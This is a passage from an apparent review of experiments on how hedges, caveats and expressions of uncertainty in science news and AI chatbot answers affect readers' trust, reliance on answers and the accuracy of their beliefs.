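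The researchers shortened nine press releases and presented them as news stories to people recruited online. One story reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Depending on the version, it ended with no caveat, with a general caveat (the scientists stressed the need for more research before generalising), or with the general caveat and a specific reason for it (the task was simple and missed some components of mind-reading). Each participant read three stories of each kind.

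After each story, 83 people rated from 0 to 100 how confident the researchers seemed in their findings. The general caveat lowered the average rating by 13.6 points and the specific one by 18.9. These differences correspond to Cohen's d values of 0.90 and 1.18, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the individual ratings. With a d of 1.18, a randomly chosen rating of the story without a caveat would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the story with the specific caveat about 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a d of 0.2.

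Another 99 people rated how cautious the researchers were. The average rating was 41 without a caveat, 57 with the general one and 62 with the specific one, with no clear sign that education changed the effect. Caveats did not detectably change how interesting or understandable readers found the stories. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were as willing to put forward press releases with caveats as those without.

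The researchers then tested caveats that had no bearing on the conclusions. In the testosterone story, the caveat was that the hormone had also increased activity in a brain region whose function scientists debate. These irrelevant caveats still lowered perceived confidence among 99 readers, by 6.3 points (d = 0.21). The same material had no such effect when it was introduced as exciting, so readers were responding partly to the label. This can help a writer explain a technical limitation, but it also means that an irrelevant caveat can make a sound finding seem weaker.

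When 98 young adults read complete press releases, real caveats had a smaller effect (d = 0.36). The researchers seemed more confident by a similar amount (d = 0.40) when the story had an appealing topic and a simple message. Simplifying a text may therefore make its claims sound more certain even if every caveat is kept.

These results measure how sure the scientists seemed to readers, not what readers believed. Bott and colleagues asked about the scientists' certainty, so readers who had just been told that the scientists wanted more research had almost been given the answer. In the experiment with the largest effects, people read the caveat immediately before giving a rating, and each person saw stories with and without caveats, which made the contrast easy to notice. Bott and colleagues mention other experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, then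 read that the closet was empty, and many still referred to the cylinders afterward. A caveat could fade from memory in the same way, and a rating taken seconds later would not show this.

### Doubt in words and doubt in numbers

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared expressing uncertainty in words with expressing it as a range, in an experiment with 1,122 people. Each person read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group read only the estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower".

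The table shows the average ratings, combined across the three topics. Higher numbers mean more uncertainty or more trust.

| Rating | Estimate only | With a range | With words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain (d = 0.45) but did not significantly reduce trust in it. The verbal statement had a much larger effect on perceived uncertainty (d = 1.17) and cut trust in the number by one point (d = 0.75). The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, so the vague wording probably left readers with more doubt than the statistics justified.

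A second experiment varied the amount of uncertainty. Some readers saw a range half or twice as wide, and others read that the number could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.055). Readers trusted the number a little more when the uncertainty was small than when it was medium, but their trust did not fall further when it was large. Readers may not know whether a range is wide without something to compare it with, but van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that this can't explain why "slightly" and "a lot" had such similar effects. Like the readers who saw the nonsense caveats, these readers seem to have noticed that there was doubt but not how much.

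The researchers ran four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the *BBC News* website. They conclude that giving uncertainty as numbers has only a minor effect on trust. People's prior beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that stating uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. The effect on trust in the source was inconsistent, as it had been for van der Bles and colleagues. The paper advises against replacing a quantified uncertainty with a general remark that "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

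AI systems may do this. The models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested used similar middling phrases for very different amounts of uncertainty. A summary that replaces an interval with "some uncertainty" still contains a hedge, so counting hedges would not reveal a problem, but the vague wording could lead readers to trust a good estimate too little.

### Effects on belief and intention

People can see that a scientist is cautious without changing their own view of a treatment, so *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2023) measured attitudes and intentions as well as trust. Its data come from April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States. It used a *Scientific American* article about a study suggesting that the vaccine may protect people whether or not they have side effects such as chills.

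Each of 415 US adults read one of four versions. Two used words such as "may" and "could", and had the scientists admit that they didn't know why people react differently to the vaccine. The other two used words such as "shows" and "will" and omitted the admission. One version of each kind described the study as a preprint, a paper posted online before other scientists have formally reviewed it. All four included a researcher's assurance that a lack of side effects was no reason to worry about the vaccine's efficacy.

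Hedging raised the perceived uncertainty of the science from 3.09 to 3.43 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.26). Attitudes to the vaccine fell from 5.65 to 5.29, and intention to get it fell from 5.60 to 5.15 (d = 0.21 for both). Readers of the hedged versions also trusted the scientists and the article slightly less. The preprint label had no effect on any outcome, probably because few people knew what it meant. Only a quarter of participants gave one of the four definitions of a preprint that the researchers were looking for.

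The hedges were about whether side effects are a sign of protection, not whether the vaccine works, yet people became less favourable towards the vaccine itself. Ratcliff and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that the topic and timing made readers unusually alert to signs of doubt. They also say some people may have misread the article as casting doubt on what health authorities had told them about side effects.

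The effect of hedging varied between readers. It significantly lowered attitudes and intentions only among people with less interest in hearing about tentative or limited findings, about 40% of the sample. It also had a negative effect on the 47% who were less inclined to see medical knowledge as changing, but improved attitudes among the 9% who were most inclined to see it that way. However, the researchers measured interest in uncertain findings after people had read the article, and readers of the hedged versions scored slightly lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the article may have affected the interest that is supposed to explain how people reacted to it.

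Other researchers have found no effect. In *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories*, Wang (2021) compared single hedge words with fuller statements of a study's weaknesses in news about cancer screening and treatment. Neither had a significant effect on readers' beliefs about the behaviours discussed or on their trust in cancer scientists. Ratcliff and colleagues cite an experiment in which hedged messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine did not change parents' intentions, and another in which uncertainty about COVID-19 did not change people's intention to take precautions. In a third experiment they cite, however, college students who read hedged messages thought COVID-19 vaccines less effective and were less inclined to get one.

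Hedging can also increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which college students read news about cancer research, such as work on whether lycopene, a substance in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. When the scientist who did the research explained its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, though their ratings of expertise did not change. A chatbot that drops a researcher's own caveat may therefore remove a reason to trust the researcher.

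Small effects would produce roughly this mixture of results. If the true effect on vaccine attitudes were the 0.21 that Ratcliff and colleagues measured, an experiment of the same size would detect it only a little over half the time. A null result from a study of this size is weak evidence that hedges do nothing. The positive results call for similar caution, because differences as large as those in attitudes and intentions would arise by chance about 3% of the time if hedging had no effect.

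### How readers interpret generics

Peters and colleagues measured how much more widely readers think a conclusion applies when it is written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"). They took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and biomedical papers and wrote each in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with "might" or "the study suggests". On five-point scales, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. Each person saw only one version of a given conclusion.

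Across all groups, including the two language models tested, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower. Hedging reduced credibility by 0.14 points, but the past tense raised it by 0.05. A writer can therefore narrow a claim by putting it in the past tense without making it less believable. These results support Peters and Chin-Yee's decision to count a switch to the present tense as a generalisation, because readers interpret present-tense claims more broadly.

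The next table shows how other groups' ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the five-point scales.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of engaging further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

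Changing a generic claim to the past tense also lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople's. A biomedical researcher who chooses "lowered" over "lowers" may therefore overestimate how much the public notices the difference.

The figures for ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek come from 50 responses each, which show how consistently each model answers and are not comparable to a sample of 50 people. Peters and colleagues also caution that the ratings reveal stable patterns in the models' output, not beliefs. ChatGPT-5 rated generics a full point more credible than laypeople did. When asked for the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size, it chose a generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. "This study suggests" was the choice of 64% of people and 56% of DeepSeek's responses.

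People disliked "might", and one respondent commented that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Others thought "suggests" made a solid result sound weak. The experiment combined the two words into a single hedged condition, so "might" may have caused more of the drop in credibility than "suggests" did.

Peters and colleagues did not score the ratings against the evidence for each conclusion, so the gaps between experts' and laypeople's ratings show that the two groups disagreed, but not which was closer to the truth. The 18 conclusions differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. Many large trials have shown that statins reduce heart attacks and strokes, whereas far less research supports the conclusion that musicians and actors "reject creativity myths". An expert who gives both a low rating could be further from the truth about statins than a layperson who gives both a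 high one.

### Stronger belief and more accurate belief

Whether a stronger belief is more accurate depends on the evidence. Suppose a hedged sentence leaves a reader 60% confident in a claim, and an unhedged one leaves the same reader 80% confident. If the evidence warrants 90% confidence, the unhedged sentence leaves the reader 10 points off and the hedged one 30 points off. If the evidence warrants only 50%, these errors are reversed. If it warrants 70%, halfway between the two beliefs, both sentences leave the reader 10 points off.

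More generally, let *h* be the reader's confidence after the hedged text, *u* the higher confidence after the unhedged text, and *w* the confidence that the evidence warrants. The unhedged text leaves the reader closer to the evidence when

*w* > (*h* + *u*) / 2.

Whether hedged or unhedged text brings a reader's confidence closer to what the evidence warrants depends on the reader as well as the claim. If a sceptic would be 20% confident after reading the hedged text and 40% confident after the unhedged text, the unhedged text is better for them even if the evidence warrants only 50%. If a credulous reader would be 85% confident after the hedged text and 95% confident after the unhedged text, the hedged text is better even if the evidence warrants 88%.

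*Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) reports two experiments in which stronger belief was also more accurate. People who held health misconceptions were given explanations of what scientists know. Explanations with tentative phrases such as "evidence suggests" corrected the misconceptions, but those with assertive phrases such as "this is proven" corrected them most effectively. People also found the assertive versions more convincing and thought they conveyed more confidence.

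These experiments come closer to measuring accuracy than those on trust, because they tested whether people gave up a mistaken belief. But the explanations were meant to correct errors, so whatever made them more persuasive also made readers more accurate. Adding "this is proven" would probably make a false explanation more persuasive too. The results are a good reason for a chatbot to state settled science plainly, but not to drop the "may" from a report of a single new study, since only about half of the social and behavioural science papers in the large replication project replicated.

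#### The CDC's revised wording on vaccines and autism

Adding doubt can also mislead, as a change to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) website shows. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that until November 2025, the site stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". The revised page calls the claim that vaccines do not cause autism unsupported, on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause it.

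*Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors* traces the suspicion that vaccines cause autism to a 1998 case series in *The Lancet*, which the journal later retracted. No credible evidence for a link has appeared since, and numerous studies have found no association. Studies can show that any effect is very small, but they can never exclude every possible effect, so "not ruled out" would apply to almost any harm that researchers looked for and didn't find. A reader is likely to take the phrase to mean that the question is still open.

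Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and colleagues tested the revision in an experiment published in *Science* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, they divided 2,989 US adults into three groups. One read the earlier statement, one read the revised statement and one read neither. The University of Copenhagen (2026), where some of the researchers work, says the aim was to find out what happens when authorities communicate uncertainty even though the research is fairly clear-cut.

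People who read the revised statement thought side effects were more likely, worried more about vaccine safety and were less inclined to get vaccinated, according to LISAvienna, an Austrian life-science organisation. They also trusted the CDC less and were more prone to conspiratorial reasoning. CIDRAP reports that the effect was similar regardless of readers' politics, but does not give the size of any of these effects.

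Böhm and colleagues asked for ratings of risk, not probabilities, but the evidence is clear enough to show that the revised wording made people's beliefs less accurate. Many people were also unsure enough to be swayed. In a 2019 Gallup survey cited in *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors*, 10% of US adults believed that vaccines were linked to autism and 46% were unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) likewise describes most people as uncertain rather than firmly wrong.

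However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of hedging, because the revised statement also alleged that health authorities had "ignored" studies supporting a link. That accusation alone could reduce trust and encourage conspiratorial thinking, so the phrase "not ruled out" may account for only part of the measured effect.

#### Accurate hedges with misleading effects

The COVID-19 experiment is a less obvious case because its hedges were accurate. The original *Scientific American* article contained them, and the study it described was preliminary, so readers of the hedged versions were right to see more uncertainty in the claim about side effects. But by April 2021 large trials had already shown that the main vaccines used in the United States were highly effective. Readers who became less favourable to vaccination because they doubted a secondary claim ended up with views less consistent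 with that evidence. A summary without the hedges would have been less faithful to the article but might have given some readers a more accurate view of the vaccine.

A writer could respond to this finding by making clear what each hedge applies to, rather than by deleting hedges. However, all four versions included an assurance about efficacy, and it did not prevent the effect. A model summarising such an article might do better to put the well-established claim and the uncertain one in separate sentences, each with its own degree of confidence, but Ratcliff and colleagues did not test that.

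*Claims of causality in health news*, which reports a trial on press releases, recommends wording such as "may cause" for most correlational findings and direct statements for most experimental ones. Readers could then learn something about the evidence from the verb alone. AI rewriting could undermine this convention. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested made tentative scientific sentences more certain and confident ones less certain, which would make strong and weak findings harder to tell apart.

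### Scoring beliefs against the evidence

Researchers cannot directly test the accuracy of readers' beliefs with trust ratings alone. They need both strong and weak claims, whose strength they know, and a measure of how far each reader's belief is from what the evidence warrants. *Understanding education policy preferences* illustrates this approach with experiments on policymakers in 35 developing countries, although the experiments were not about hedging. The policymakers first guessed the size of an education programme's effect. They then learned the actual result and estimated what the effect would be if someone repeated the project in their own country.

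The researchers compared the two errors. If an official guessed 3 points when the true effect was 2, and then estimated 2 points for a repeat, the error fell from 1 point to zero. The same calculation would work for hedged and unhedged accounts of a finding. But it treats one study's result as the correct answer for every country, and an official may have good reasons to expect a smaller effect at home. An experiment on hedging would need a better benchmark, such as a systematic review or the outcome of later replications, so that readers get credit for doubting a result that deserves doubt.

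Rating scales also make it hard to express the effects as a change in probability. The 0.36-point drop in vaccine attitudes is 6% of the scale's range, but this doesn't mean that people became six percentage points less confident that the vaccine works. Some probably changed their view of the evidence, and others may have found vaccination less appealing. Likewise, Bott and colleagues found large effects on how confident researchers seemed to readers, but these don't show how much readers' own confidence changed.

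Most of these experiments also measured the response to one short reading session. The effect might fade within days as readers forget the claim or its caveat, or it might build up over many exposures, particularly to the same unhedged claim. Trust could change even more slowly. An unhedged claim that persuades people today may damage scientists' credibility if a later study contradicts it, and an experiment that ends with the questionnaire would measure only the persuasion. Someone who asks a chatbot about health every week might also stop noticing "may" if it appears in every answer.

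## Experiments on people who read confident or hesitant AI answers

Readers notice hedges in human-written science news, but the hedges change their impression of the researchers more than their own beliefs. A chatbot may itself be wrong, so its "I'm not sure" gives readers information about the system as well as the subject. Experiments with AI answers therefore tend to measure reliance, meaning whether people adopt the answer they are given, and mostly use questions whose correct answers the experimenters know.

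### Medical questions with and without "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, choosing four that were right and four that were wrong. One of these groups read the answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). All participants could consult other sources.

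| Measure | Unhedged answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to rely on the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI by six points and raised accuracy by nine. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by too little to rule out chance. People without AI were at least as accurate as any other group. They reported using their own web search for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% in the group that read unhedged answers.

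The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people agreed less often with wrong answers, probably because the hedges prompted them to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They were also about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so a few hedges may have made them wary of the whole system. That wariness helped because the system was wrong half the time; with a system that was right 90% of the time, there would have been far fewer errors to catch.

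The impersonal hedge is closer to what a scientist writes because it is about the question, not the speaker. Its effect also seems to have been more confined to the hedged answers. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop from 79.5% to 73.4% was not significant. Only the first-person hedges made people less willing to rely on the system in future, which matters if users can choose products that hedge less.

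Other researchers have found much larger effects from wording alone. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of several dozen phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% for a phrase beginning "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the full range is far too wide to be chance. These readers had little besides the phrase to judge by, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had a full paragraph with links. Hedges probably influence readers less when the surrounding text is longer.

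### The gap between what a model knows and what users think it knows

On some kinds of question, the probability that a language model assigns to its answer indicates fairly well whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's confidence users pick up from that text. The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice and covered many academic subjects, and the others were short trivia questions.

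The calibration gap is the difference between how well calibrated people and the models were, and people did much worse. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly drawn pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

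In announcing the study, UC Irvine (2025) said that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The choice of questions weakens that conclusion. To spread the models' confidence evenly, the researchers included many more hard questions than a random sample would contain, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55% and 50% of theirs correctly. A participant with a reasonable idea of the models' usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident on these questions. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because a reader who overestimates every answer could still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

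In a second experiment, the models opened their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step for all three models. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones inspired more than an answer given with only a statement of how sure the model was. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that keeps every hedge could therefore still raise a reader's confidence by giving long explanations.

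Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only those of their existing ratings in which doubtful wording accompanied a low-confidence answer or firm wording accompanied a high-confidence one. Both gaps narrowed, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. People had learned which answers to doubt but had no better answer to give. A reader who doubts a scientific claim can at least believe it less strongly, which a forced choice between four options does not allow.

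### Plain statements and emphatic ones

If confidence simply persuaded, each step up in certainty would move readers further. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, found otherwise. Their 304 participants judged factual claims, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and opinions taken from an online debating forum. For each one they moved a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI response and then moved the slider again. The responses had either little detail or several facts, sources and statistics, and came in three levels of confidence:

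- low, with hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "might"
- medium, with neither hedges nor emphasis
- high, with phrases such as "undoubtedly" or "I can confidently say"

Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium and 13.2 after high. Only medium-confidence responses made people significantly more likely to change sides than low-confidence responses did. More detail increased both the average shift and the likelihood of changing sides, so detailed responses with medium confidence had the largest overall effect.

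Despite their label, the "medium" responses were ordinary flat statements, which the researchers noticed the model wrote by default. Going from low to medium, as happens when an AI system deletes a hedge, added five points. Going from medium to high means adding "undoubtedly", which summaries of research seldom do, and it seems to have removed two of those points. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence provokes resistance. They compared the medium and high responses only with the low ones, not with each other, so the two-point drop is less certain than the five-point rise.

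On present evidence, removing a hedge persuades readers more reliably than adding emphasis does. Steyvers and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because readers rated the AI as more likely to be right when it said "I am sure" than when it said "I am somewhat sure". But "somewhat sure" is still a hedge, and the study did not measure what readers themselves then believed. A reader can take "undoubtedly" as a sign that the system is confident and still dislike being pushed. Hunsberger and colleagues found an advantage for "this is proven", but they compared it with a hedged statement, not a plain one.

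Part of the hedges' effect came from people who moved away from the AI's position, which happened after 22.7% of hedged responses and 17.6% of plain ones. Some of these people had misread which side the AI was on. Others may have taken the hedging as a reason to believe the opposite.

In the factual task, the AI was always right, and the share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. Hedges slowed this shift. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, and hedges protected people from error. The two results are compatible, and they mean that a hedge's effect on accuracy in such experiments depends heavily on how many wrong answers the researchers include.

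### Confidence in wrong answers

People who are uncertain should sometimes decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this behaviour with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about films and could decline any of them. Some could also consult an AI system.

The researchers chose questions they expected the AI to get wrong. They asked about small visual details that people rarely describe online, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all missed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Following the AI's advice therefore could not be explained as sensible reliance on an accurate source, although participants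 had no way of knowing the AI was unreliable on these questions.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat using wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next two experiments also varied whether people won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. In each pair of figures below, the figure without AI comes first.

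| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| Second | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| Third | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | not asked |
| Third | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | not asked |

If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, people with no AI advice and no money at stake were well calibrated on average, with 30% confidence and 28% correct. With AI they were 76% confident and 10% correct. Offering money made people consult the AI a little less (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in the second experiment) and improved their accuracy, but it restored little of their willingness to decline to answer. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. People declined to answer 1% of questions without money at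 stake and 7% with it, compared with 35% and 39% without AI.

These experiments compared having AI advice with having none. They did not compare hedged advice with unhedged advice, so they don't show how much of the lost caution a hedge such as "I'm not sure" would restore. Kim and colleagues' results suggest it would restore some, since people used the AI's answer less when it opened with a hedge.

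Marcoccia and colleagues describe related work by Shaw and Nave (2026), who use "cognitive surrender" to mean letting an AI system's judgement replace one's own. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern. The film experiments also measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not.

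Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser over time. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and each had two possible answers. Participants discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then checked whether it could persuade participants in the fifth.

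When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference the researchers do not treat as real. Even after a long exchange of arguments, people could not tell which assistant was reliable. They mostly trusted the assistant at first and stopped only when they saw it fail.

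The fifth question in these two experiments was one the participant had been least sure about, so the rates apply to people without a firm view. Most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar study probably have no firm view either. However, the assistants were told to argue for a side, which makes them more forceful than a chatbot that summarises a paper. In a further experiment, a message that only stated the supposedly correct answer persuaded people much less than a conversation did.

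### Hedges in the right place

Hedging every answer would lower trust in good and bad answers alike, so hedges have to fall mainly on the bad ones to help a reader who cannot check. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a visual puzzle to test how much this placement matters. In recorded games, a person had described a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, had picked one from 24 similar pieces that the person could not see. The study's 210 participants read the exchange and said whether they would accept the AI's choice, which was right only 36% of the time.

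Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the original messages, which tended to be vague and often just repeated the person's description. The second added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. The third and fourth kept that description and added hedges. In the third, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to hedge about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones. In the fourth, the messages included a hedge wherever the model's reported uncertainty passed a fixed level. The fifth used the original messages but also showed the pieces on the board.

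| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges placed on wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones. Well-placed hedges improved their decisions about as much as seeing the board did. For the wrong choices that carried these hedges, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedges, while acceptance of the right choices fell only slightly.

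When hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of hedged wrong choices fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of hedged right choices fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that well-placed hedges help. The 87% and 49% come from only 13 choices, the researchers report no significance test for them, and the overall fall in acceptance of right choices was not quite significant (p = 0.09).

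The model's hedges failed because its uncertainty barely predicted its errors. It was wrong on 69% of the choices it flagged and about 64% of all its choices, so flagging at random would have worked nearly as well. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide on the questions Steyvers and colleagues used, and their simulation accordingly found a benefit from matching words to confidence. Kim and colleagues' hedges helped even though they were placed at random, but their participants could search the web, and a badly placed hedge can still help someone who responds to it by checking. Participants in the puzzle experiment could only accept the choice, reject it or ask for more, and none of these changed what they saw.

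This problem is easier to solve for a summary of research than for a puzzle. When an AI system summarizes a paper, the authors have already marked which claims are uncertain, so the system can copy their "may" without estimating anything. Authors sometimes overstate their findings in abstracts, but they know how the study was done. When someone asks a question without providing a source, the system has to assess the strength of the evidence itself, and if it hedges based on its own estimate of difficulty, it may hedge well-established findings.

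### Confidence labels and other indicators

Developers could leave an answer's wording alone and show uncertainty next to it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a physics calculation, houseplant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong; the wrong medical answer, for instance, gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or links with an added sentence, such as one saying that few sources agreed.

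The confidence indicators made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, so even answers marked as doubtful scored above the midpoint. The gap between right and wrong answers was equally small, at 3.78 and 3.63. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, its correctness was the main influence on people's trust in the chatbot, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect.

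In interviews, eight users all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she would not need to. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, one of the least common ways of verifying an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was.

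More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions much like those Kim and colleagues used, again with an AI that was right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw answers in which the words the model had chosen with less certainty appeared in deeper shades of red. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into separate claims, each with its own score.

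Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but it also made them check less. They opened the links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when there was no indicator, and did fewer web searches. None of the displays improved accuracy. People may have felt that the diagram meant somebody had already checked the answer, as the user in the interview did with the high-confidence label. The scores were often overconfident when the AI was wrong, because the researchers wanted to reproduce current methods. Better estimates might have helped more.

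The contrast with Kim and colleagues' results suggests that readers are less likely to overlook or misread a hedge at the start of a sentence than a number beside the sentence. No one has compared the two in a single experiment where both were placed equally well. The closest test is Warren and colleagues' version with sources and a sentence about confidence, which did no better than the labels on perceived accuracy.

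### From trivia and images to scientific findings

Most of the questions in these experiments have right or wrong answers, whereas a single study usually warrants only partial confidence in its finding. None of the experiments measured whether people's beliefs matched the strength of the evidence. Their findings about reliance, such as how easily people accept an answer stated without hedging, apply to science more directly than their accuracy figures, which depend on error rates the researchers set. For example, results from an AI that gets every film detail wrong are little help in estimating how often a chatbot misleads people about diet.

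People who read about science also rarely find out whether what they read was true. Someone who follows a chatbot's directions to a shop learns the same day whether they were right, but someone who takes a supplement because a summary said that it "prevents" a disease may never find out, since staying healthy would not prove that it worked. Jones and colleagues found that people failed to discount a bad adviser under these conditions, and in Warren and colleagues' experiment, seeing the answer overrode first impressions. Experience is therefore unlikely to correct an unwarranted belief about most scientific claims. This is a stronger reason for concern than any of the accuracy figures, though the evidence comes from five short conversations and a single screenshot, and people do sometimes hear about failed replications in the news.

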